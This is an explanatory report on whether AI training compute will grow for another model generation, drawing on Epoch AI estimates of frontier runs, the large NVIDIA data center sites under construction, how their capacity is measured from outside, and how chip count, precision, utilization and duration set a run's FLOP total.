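# Will AI training compute keep growing for at least one more model generation? The evidence from clusters being built

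## What the question asks and the argument for expecting more scaling

AI developers train large models on clusters of specialized chips. The computation used to train the largest models grew about four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, a trend called scaling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks this growth, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took 3 × 10²³ operations and that training GPT-4 (2023), less than three years later, took 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. The group also attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale, so forecasters care whether the increases continue.

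Much larger clusters of NVIDIA chips are now operating or under construction. Some forecasters infer that at least one more step up in training compute is likely, since companies have already committed much of the money and chosen the sites. That inference depends on several things besides construction, and on what counts as a step.

### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into the final training of one model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A cluster's speed is a different quantity, the number of operations its chips can do each second, in FLOP/s. Four numbers connect the two:

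training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice. Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. NVIDIA rates an A100 at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster's peak was about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Ninety-five days at that speed would come to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 therefore implies a utilization of a little under a third. A model's training compute depends on how long and how well the developer runs the cluster, as well as on the cluster's peak speed.

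The final training has two stages. In pretraining, usually the longer one, a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training follows and consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading process rewards good answers. Both stages count toward training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training until developers found better post-training techniques around September 2024.

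Inference means running a finished model, whether for paying customers or the developer's own research staff. It uses the same kinds of chip as training, so the two compete for chips. According to one estimate in Transformer's article, inference accounts for 44% of OpenAI's computing. Experiments take another large share, because developers test many training recipes at small scale before committing to a long run.

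A developer's total compute can therefore rise while its training compute falls. Epoch AI used press reports and projections to estimate OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Yet it judged that GPT-5, the flagship of 2025, used less compute in its final training than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. The accounting is unclear when a large model generates training data for a small one, because some of the small model's ability then comes from the large model's training. Counting only one model's final training keeps totals comparable but leaves out that contribution, so it understates the compute needed to make the small model.

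### Three meanings of "one more generation"

People use "generation" for a new version number, for a new design of chip, and for a several-fold rise in training compute. In OpenAI's early history the version number was a fair guide to the compute. Epoch AI puts the old pattern at roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole number. GPT-4.5 fits it reasonably well: the run plausibly took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a guess from the cluster OpenAI probably used, and that would be fifteen times GPT-4. Half a step on a hundredfold scale is tenfold. (Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI had hoped to call this model GPT-5.)

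After that, version numbers stopped tracking training compute. GPT-5 got a new whole number but used less training compute than its predecessor. If the pattern had continued after GPT-4, a GPT-6 would have needed 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take 100,000 of NVIDIA's current Blackwell chips about 25 years at their full 16-bit speed.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has the subtitle "A new generation of intelligence", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of a "generational leap". Those phrases describe what the model can do. On compute, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this was its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that NVIDIA sells for AI). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman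 About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to say whether Astra came from a new pretraining run or how large the model was. Training compute also depends on how long the chips ran and how fully they were used, so outsiders can't tell from the chip count whether the run was twice or twenty times the size of the one before.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed about eleven weeks later; OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. More post-training on an existing model can produce such gains. Eleven weeks is also little time to train a larger model from scratch, unless OpenAI had started well before it released the first Astra. The new version number is therefore weak evidence of a new generation in terms of compute.

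Chip designs are a better guide to how much training compute is possible, but a poor guide to how much developers use. NVIDIA followed the A100 with the H100 and then Blackwell. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. With the same number of the newer chips, a developer can train a model three times as large in the same time, or repeat the old run on a third of the chips and use the rest to serve customers. A developer can also exceed its previous record without a new design by buying more of the old chips or training for longer. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports NVIDIA's chief executive as saying that Astra was trained on Blackwell hardware, so in that case a new chip and a record run coincided.

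| Model | Version number | Chip generation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | half a step | probably new (H100 after A100) | up, perhaps fifteenfold on GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 | whole step | unclear | probably down from GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | whole step | new (Blackwell) | OpenAI's largest run; multiple unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | fraction of a step | unclear | no sign of a larger run |

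From here on, a model generation means a step to a new model whose training takes several times as much compute as any of its developer's earlier models. This definition uses compute because the evidence from construction is about how much arithmetic developers will be able to do. A doubling is too small to count, a fivefold increase counts, and a threefold increase is arguable. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders often have to estimate whether a step has happened.

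A new generation in this sense is not necessarily a better product. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat them.

### A weak claim and a strong one

"Training compute will keep growing" can mean that the next largest run will use more compute than the last one, or that growth will stay on its past trend. The second claim is stronger, and the evidence for the two differs a good deal.

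The strong claim has a number attached. With data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of four to five times a year across several ways of choosing the models, including the ten largest at any given time and the top models of individual companies. As a check, it started from GPT-3 and projected forward to GPT-4's release date. Growth of 4x a year predicted 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5x predicted 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of the 2 × 10²⁵ it had estimated for GPT-4. Compounding makes the trend demanding. A developer that waits two years between record runs has to make the second one 16 to 25 times larger to stay on it, and after three years the factor is 64 to 125. (OpenAI's old hundredfold step was thus about three years of ordinary growth.)

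So one claim can easily be true while the other is false. A run 1.5 times as large as the previous record would make the weak claim true but would not be a new generation. A run five times as large as the record would be a new generation, but if it took three years to arrive, it would still fall far below the trend.

Construction alone supports the strong claim less well than one might expect. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. That is very fast, but still slower than four to five times a year. Developers can make up the difference for a while by training for longer, using several sites, raising utilization or giving one run a larger share of the chips they own, but they can't keep increasing any of these indefinitely.

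There may be a precedent for such a catch-up. Epoch AI found that growth in the training compute of the largest models slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year. One explanation it offered, without much confidence, is that early experiments used little of the computing power already available, so researchers could expand quickly until they needed dedicated clusters. After that, the supply of machines limited their growth.

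The number of large models can also grow without the largest training run getting much bigger. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. An extrapolation gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but that could happen if many developers reached the same size and none went much beyond it.

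### Earlier versions of the argument

The forecast began as an extrapolation. In its trend study, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing by a factor of four to five each year in the near future, "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs", and left analysis of the bottlenecks for later work.

Around the end of 2024, people discussing AI forecasting online began to base the argument more on the cost and build time of physical clusters. Clusters of 100,000 H100 chips, which OpenAI, xAI and Meta had recently obtained, cost about $5 billion each. The next systems would draw about a gigawatt, cost $25 billion to $40 billion, and arrive in late 2025 or early 2026. They reasoned that because such systems take so long to finance and build, the training compute available to the leading labs for the next two to three years was already largely settled, barring a shocking commercial success,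 though the labs could still choose how to use it.

This determines how much compute a lab has available, which limits the size of its largest training run but doesn't guarantee that the lab will do a run that large. The people who made the argument recognized this. They reasoned that a lab didn't urgently need to put all its new chips into one product, and might do better to use them for research that would impress investors in time for the next round of construction.

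GPT-5 then made the gap between available compute and training compute hard to ignore, and the versions from autumn 2025 try to explain it. Transformer's article describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, caused by a chip shortage and the arrival of cheaper post-training. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Using that much of the company's hardware for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", You said, and he expected no new pretraining run of that size until 2027. In the same article, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference.

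Epoch AI was more optimistic. It argued that developers had the capacity for a much larger run, because data centers had kept growing while training runs had not, and that post-training was expanding too fast to remain a low-compute substitute for long. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's description of Astra is accurate, that prediction came true, but this one success supports only the weak claim. Epoch AI itself thought that a return to the old trend might not last long.

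### The argument in six premises

Put together from these versions, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Larger clusters will be ready.** Builders finish the sites, install the chips and connect the power by the time a developer wants to start.
2. **The clusters hold enough compute.** Chips, speed, utilization and a practical number of months multiply out to several times the previous largest run.
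3. **Their chips can work on one run.** The network lets them exchange results fast enough to act as a single training cluster, even where they sit in different buildings or different cities.
4. **Developers will use them for it.** At least one developer gives a large run enough of its chips for long enough, at the expense of customers and experiments.
5. **Training methods still reward larger runs.** More compute in the final training buys an improvement that the developer cannot get more cheaply in some other way.
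6. **Investment lasts until the run is done.** Money for the remaining construction, the electricity and the staff does not dry up partway.

If all six hold for the same company, at least one developer will complete a new generation, and one is enough to set a record. A cloud company that rents all its chips to others and a lab with excellent training methods but no large cluster will not produce a large run unless they make a deal.

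Four kinds of change could break the argument. A fall in investment defeats premise 6, and if it comes early enough it also defeats premise 1, because builders stop work on half-finished sites. Hardware trouble can defeat any of premises 1 to 3, because chips may arrive late, run slower than promised, or fail too often to work together in very large numbers. A change in training methods weakens premise 5. Repurposing a cluster for inference or experiments defeats only premise 4.

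These changes are unlikely to come one at a time. With GPT-5, a new training method coincided with a shortage of spare chips, and it is hard to say how much either would have mattered alone. If larger runs stopped being worthwhile, developers would move chips to other work and investors would have less reason to fund the next site, so premises 4 and 6 would weaken along with premise 5. Strong customer demand brings in money for new clusters, but it also makes it profitable to use those clusters for inference instead of training.

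## The largest NVIDIA clusters being built and when they will be ready

Outsiders can check the first of the six premises better than the others. A data center that draws as much electricity as a city needs cooling units, a substation and many permits, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses such evidence to track 99 AI data centers. Seven of the largest run NVIDIA chips or probably will. Four of the seven already hold the equivalent of more than 750,000 H100s each, one is partly open, and two have nothing running yet.

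Epoch AI describes each site mainly by its IT power and its computing capacity. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overhead, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Computing capacity is given in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak 8-bit speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Neither measures how much of a site is used for training, since one data center may serve several users and tasks at once.

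### The seven sites

Epoch AI's latest estimates, as of early December 2026:

| Site | Users | Chips | IT power, now → planned (MW) | H100-equivalents, now → planned (thousands) | Planned build-out complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | GB200, GB300 | 1,246 → 1,531 | 1,475 → 1,824 | early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | GB200, probably B300 | 824 → 824 | 1,019 → 1,019 | November 2026 |
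| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | probably B300 | 676 → 1,022 | 770 → 1,164 | third quarter of 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | GB200 | 636 → 636 | 769 → 769 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | GB200 so far | 369 → 2,263 | 446 → 4,528 | second quarter of 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | undisclosed | 0 → 1,632 | 0 → 4,143 | first quarter of 2028 |
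| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | NVIDIA, model undisclosed | 0 → 1,750 | 0 → 5,104 | fourth quarter of 2028 |

(B200 and B300 are chips of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. GB200 and GB300 are the versions that NVIDIA packages with a general-purpose processor.)

Colossus 2 is the largest and best-documented site. It belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business used to be called xAI. SpaceX also rents out part of the capacity, and it disclosed chip counts in a stock market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports about 110,000 GB200 chips in the first cluster and 110,000 GB300 chips in the second, and says the next expansion added at least 220,000 more. IT power rose from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026, and at the end of November Epoch AI raised its estimate to 1,246 MW.

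The final size of Colossus 2 is less clear. The planned figures in the table date from August, before that revision. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, gives 1.7 GW once two more buildings open. On December 6, Musk wrote that the site would be about twice 1,246 MW within roughly 30 days, but gave no chip counts, according to Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026). The claim fits his earlier plan, reported in ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), to have about 1.2 million Blackwell chips by the end of the year. At the power per chip in SpaceX's filing, that many would need around 2.7 GW. But when Musk spoke earlier of 1 GW at Colossus 2, satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 MW, according to the same ServerNews article. The doubling may well happen, though probably not in 30 days.

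The opening date for the last quarter of Abilene's capacity is an estimate. The campus has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on September 10 that it had delivered six of them, or 618 MW and about 764,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two will open on November 1. Its reasoning is that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 then took seven months to open. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 opening in late May, after eight months, which would move Building 8 to late November. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), also based on satellite data, reported that Buildings 3 and 4 were still offline in June, which would push the date back further.

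Meta Prometheus consists of ordinary buildings, rented space and weatherproof tents in an Ohio business park. An infrared drone video from August 31 showed hot roof vents on four tents in a group of six, while the gas plant beside them was running about 69% of its turbine capacity. The two observations agree and support an estimate of 471 MW for the whole site at that date. The 676 MW in the table assumes that two gas plants were fully running by November 30, as Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projected in October. The figure for Fairwater Atlanta doesn't depend on future work, because Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site's second pair of buildings opened in mid-June. Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will lease two further buildings on the campus.

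The three largest planned sites are all due in 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin opened its first building in April 2026 and should open a second in February 2027, for a total of 737 MW. The other two-thirds of its planned power depends on nine buildings whose sites contractors were still grading in May, so Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates the 2028 date by adding an average build time of two years. At Hyperion, the roofs of two main buildings were finished by April 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* takes its January 2028 date from a Meta blog post about the first phase. Meta has also promised that Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will reach that.

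Stargate New Mexico is the least advanced. In June, builders had started structural work but had not completed any roofs. A stormwater permit lists the end of 2027 as the end date for that part of the construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year as a precaution.

Companies have disclosed which chips the older sites use. Microsoft has disclosed GB200 chips at Fairwater Atlanta, and Converge Digest's *Microsoft Unveils Fairwater AI Data Center in Wisconsin* reports hundreds of thousands of them for Wisconsin. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025. Epoch AI guesses that later buildings have B300 chips, partly because it noticed slightly larger chillers on an otherwise identical design. The only evidence for New Mexico is a general statement in Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025)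 that the new Stargate sites would run largely on NVIDIA hardware. Hyperion counts as an NVIDIA site mainly because Meta has mostly bought NVIDIA chips so far.

The missing chip types matter a good deal for the 2028 figures. The five operating sites have 1,100 to 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. The projections are about 2,500 per megawatt at Hyperion and 2,900 in New Mexico, so they depend on chips at least twice as efficient as those running now. With today's chips, Hyperion's 1,632 MW would power about 2 million H100-equivalents instead of the projected 4.1 million.

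Amazon and Google build at a similar scale with their own chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which it runs for Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, because its Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects 1,925 MW and 1.75 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, with newer Trainium3 chips. Google spreads its computing over many more sites. Its largest operating site is Pryor in Oklahoma, at 637,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's late-November ranking. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a more typical site, with 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

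### How Epoch AI measures a site from outside

Company announcements often mix planned and finished capacity, so they are a poor guide to what is running. In September 2025, Constellation Research reported that Abilene was operational and could deliver 5.5 GW, but only one building was running at the time, with about 0.1 GW of IT power.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group works from satellite and aerial images, permits, company statements and occasionally drone footage. It has two ways of getting from this evidence to IT power. When it knows the number and type of chips, it uses them directly:

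IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For example, SpaceX gave the server power of Colossus 2's first cluster as about 210 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 MW. Each GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so 110,000 of them equal 278,000 H100-equivalents.

For most sites nobody has published chip counts, and Epoch AI works backward from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how many chips a building can run. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in an image, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Then:

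IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates IT power from a data center's cooling capacity, after excluding heat from lighting and power supplies. For one building in Omaha with seven cooling towers of two fans each, its model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. To convert IT power to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI infers the likely chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

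Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values that Epoch AI could find, but it had tuned the model on those same data, so that range probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI expects its estimates of overall IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so if it estimates 1,000 MW, the true value is probably between about 700 and 1,400 MW.

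Misidentified equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. Independent evidence helps most with these errors. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures for total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

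Opening dates are less certain than capacities because an image shows when a roof is complete, but not when the chips inside start running. Analysts look for parked cars, leftover building materials and unfinished generators, or use rules of thumb, such as assuming that buildings at New Carlisle open five months after the roof is complete. The database is also incomplete, and Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. But Epoch AI has looked hardest for the largest data centers, so it is unlikely to have missed a bigger one.

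### The trend in the largest site, and a gap in 2027

Epoch AI estimated the growth rate of 3.3 times a year for the largest site by fitting an exponential curve, in June 2026, to the ten sites or expansions that had set a record since August 2024. To see how much errors in the data could matter, it refitted the curve 1,000 times, randomly altering the sizes and dates each time. Ninety percent of the results lay between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative rather than a true confidence interval. The range is wide enough that construction could either keep up with the old trend in training compute or fall far behind it.

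Since June, Epoch AI has lowered its estimates for Prometheus, which had supplied two of the ten records. The revision changes little, because New Carlisle was nearly as large at both dates. Comparing the two Colossus clusters also gives the same growth rate, 3.3 times a year. The original Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026.

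Most of the growth comes from larger sites. Epoch AI found in September that the record for IT power grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year comes from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

Epoch AI expected in June that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The other sites' schedules still support this. Fairwater Wisconsin should have 889,000 H100-equivalents by February and Prometheus 989,000 by July. New Carlisle's next expansion is due in March 2028.

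Colossus 2 has grown in the meantime, so the record has not yet fallen behind the fitted curve. The curve is at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the start of December 2026, almost exactly the size of Colossus 2. If the site reaches 1.8 million in February, it will still be close to the curve. If it then stops growing, it will drop below the 90% prediction interval around May, and by the end of September the curve will be at 3.9 million, more than twice the site's size. Musk's doubling would delay this, since it would put the site near 3 million in January, well above the interval.

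Epoch AI expected a return to the trend in late 2027 and early 2028, when QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Hyperion open. Its June figures put Hyperion at 3.7 million H100-equivalents on January 1, 2028. The trend for that date is 5.2 million, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 7.6 million, so the projection was 29% below the trend and barely inside the interval. Epoch AI has since raised Hyperion to 4.1 million, which is 20% below the trend. At that size, the largest site would be about two and a half months behind the trend, and growth since August 2024 would average about 3.1 times a year instead of 3.3.

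That would be a small shortfall, but the dates it depends on may slip. In June Epoch AI projected that QTS Cedar Rapids would have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026. A site of that size would have ranked third in the world on November 27, but Cedar Rapids was not in the top five. Either the work is late or Epoch AI has cut its estimate. Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings. After reviewing the known candidates, it concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028.

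### How an earlier forecast turned out

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead, during 2026. The November 2026 estimates are for IT power, which excludes that overhead, so a direct comparison would make the forecast look worse than it was.

Converting between facility power and IT power is approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a default ratio of facility power to IT power of about 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. The table uses 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene, and 1.2 for the other three.

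| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW of facility power | Facility power, late November 2026 (MW) | Estimated month of passing 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | about 1,240 | March | 1,037 |
| Colossus 2 | February | about 1,740 | June | 1,246 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | about 760 | not reached | 636 |
| Meta Prometheus | May | about 810 | not reached | 676 |
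| Stargate Abilene | July | about 1,150 | November | 824 |

Three of the five have reached the mark, between two and four months late. Only two would count if we measured IT power alone, because Abilene would fall short. With a ratio of 1.4, Atlanta and Prometheus would still fall short, at about 890 and 950 MW. Prometheus should pass the mark in January or July 2027, depending on the ratio.

Some of the misses reflect better information rather than slow building. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group stopped counting six buildings as part of Prometheus, after an industry expert explained that they did not belong to the AI cluster. The same month, it moved the date for Abilene's last two buildings from July to November, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running.

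The score is also less certain than it looks in the table. Epoch AI made both the forecast and most of the estimates, using similar methods, and an error of a factor of 1.4 could move any site except Colossus 2 across the 1 GW threshold. The estimate for New Carlisle has some independent support, since Cleanview's satellite analysis also estimated that the site passed 1 GW in March.

The compute forecast was more accurate. Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the current estimate is 5% higher.

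The plan for Fairwater Wisconsin has changed the most. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027. The current plan is for about 2.7 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI had warned that its figures for this site were more speculative than most, and they covered buildings that barely existed. Sites with buildings well under way slipped by months. Delays of that length affect when the next model generation is trained more than whether its training compute grows.

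### What holds sites up

At Prometheus, the buildings have been finished ahead of their power supply. The northern group of twelve tents looked complete in August 2026, but all twelve still needed gas plants to power them. Epoch AI expects six of those tents to remain without power until the third quarter of 2028, when a plant called Socrates the Younger should open. By contrast, Hyperion's timeline has new power stations ready for a 1.8 GW load in December 2026, about a year before the first chips are due to run.

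Getting a large grid connection can take longer than building a data center, so several developers have built their own power plants. SpaceX went furthest at Colossus 2, where it cleared land in February 2025 and had the first chips running by October. It used gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. In spring 2026 the site had about 1,300 MW of its own generation and no grid power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility, connected it at the end of November, thirteen months after the first chips started. Musk said the new supply was almost a gigawatt, but Skidmore notes that the utility did not confirm this or say how much was available immediately.

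The turbines saved time but led to legal challenges. In February 2026, civil rights and environmental groups, including the NAACP, gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines they said had no permit. Mississippi then granted an air permit for 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Campaigners appealed and filed a federal suit under the Clean Air Act. According to Skidmore, SpaceX was reported in July to have agreed to remove 69 turbines over the following year, ahead of a permanent 1.2 GW plant. State regulators upheld the permit for the 41 turbines in November.

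So far this opposition has not visibly slowed Colossus 2, which grew about fivefold in the ten months after the groups gave notice. Penalties have also been negligible next to the site's cost, which Epoch AI put at $35.8 billion in August. ServerNews reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator sought about $6.1 million because SpaceX had started earthworks at three sites before its stormwater permits applied. A court order to shut down turbines would be more serious, and the Clean Air Act suit is continuing after SpaceX recently failed to have it dismissed. Such an order would do less harm if the new grid connection really supplies close to a gigawatt.

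Some delays have causes other than power or permits. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025 and later replaced the design, so by May 2026 contractors were regrading land they had already prepared for the original design. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 missed the March 2026 date in their building permits even though the power plant beside them looked complete. Epoch AI saw few cars parked outside and thought the buildings might still be starting up.

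Stargate New Mexico combines several of these risks. It is planned to run on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would be one of the largest fuel cell systems in the world, and Cleanview found no public plan to connect it to the grid. Without a grid connection, the developers don't have to wait for new transmission lines, but the chips will have no other large source of power if the fuel cells arrive late or underperform.

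## How much training compute the next cluster could supply

Converting a number of chips into training compute takes one multiplication. Take 100,000 GB200 chips, roughly the number OpenAI says it passed with GPT-6 Astra. Each can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run achieves 35% of that speed and lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, then:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

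With 400,000 chips and the same assumptions, the total is 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The smaller figure is about 34 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a little over twice the rough guess for GPT-4.5, and somewhat more than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calls Grok 4 the largest run up to that time and describes a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as a hundred times larger, which implies Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run on 400,000 chips would use five times as much compute as Grok 4.

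OpenAI has published no FLOP figure for Astra. Its launch page mentions large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but not how much compute went into any of them. The figure of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore an estimate from the chip count under ordinary assumptions, and the true figure could be several times higher.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows, which combine the lowest values and then the highest.

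| Assumptions | 100,000 chips (FLOP) | 400,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 35% utilization, 90 days | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 25% utilization | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 45% utilization | 8.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 60 days | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 180 days | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit, 25%, 60 days | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
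| 8-bit, 45%, 180 days | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

The total changes elevenfold between the last two rows, more than the fourfold difference between the two clusters. Precision and duration account for most of that range.

Precision is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Eight-bit numbers are coarser than 16-bit ones, and a GB200 handles them twice as fast. Over the past several years training has moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and partly on to 8-bit, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of some 500 large AI systems. They also note that Epoch AI's database of models counts operations without regard to precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore nearly double its measured training compute without buying a chip, though it can't do so again without going to still coarser numbers. (In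 practice the gain is smaller, because some steps of training need the finer numbers.)

Epoch AI's essay on decentralized training calculates that 3.7 million GB200 chips running at 30% utilization for about 100 days would supply the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP mentioned above. For 100,000 chips, the same method gives 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the figure worked out here. Nearly all of the difference comes from numerical precision, because the essay's total speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s is 5.4 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which is an 8-bit speed. Precision also affects whether Astra counts as a new generation. Its run was a little over twice the size of GPT-4.5's at 16 bits, which is a doubtful case, and more than four times the size at 8 bits, which would count.

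Utilization matters less, because the plausible range is narrower. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for the large runs in their data, while Epoch AI assumes 30%. Measured chip speeds provide a more direct check. The assumptions here imply 875 trillion FLOP/s per chip. When NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, on 256 chips, it measured 606 trillion FLOP/s per chip on GB200s in earlier tests and 1,648 trillion on the newer GB300s. Some of that gap comes from software, since NVIDIA also reports that better software alone made GB300 systems 1.5 times as fast within six months. At the measured speeds, 100,000 chips would do between 4.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

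These are the seller's own results from very small clusters. Going from 256 to 1,024 chips reduced the speed per chip by only 1.5%, but Astra's cluster was about a hundred times larger than the 1,024-chip one.

Training duration is mostly the developer's choice. Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, and it argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer that starts later gets better chips and methods, so a long enough run produces a worse model than a shorter one started later. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

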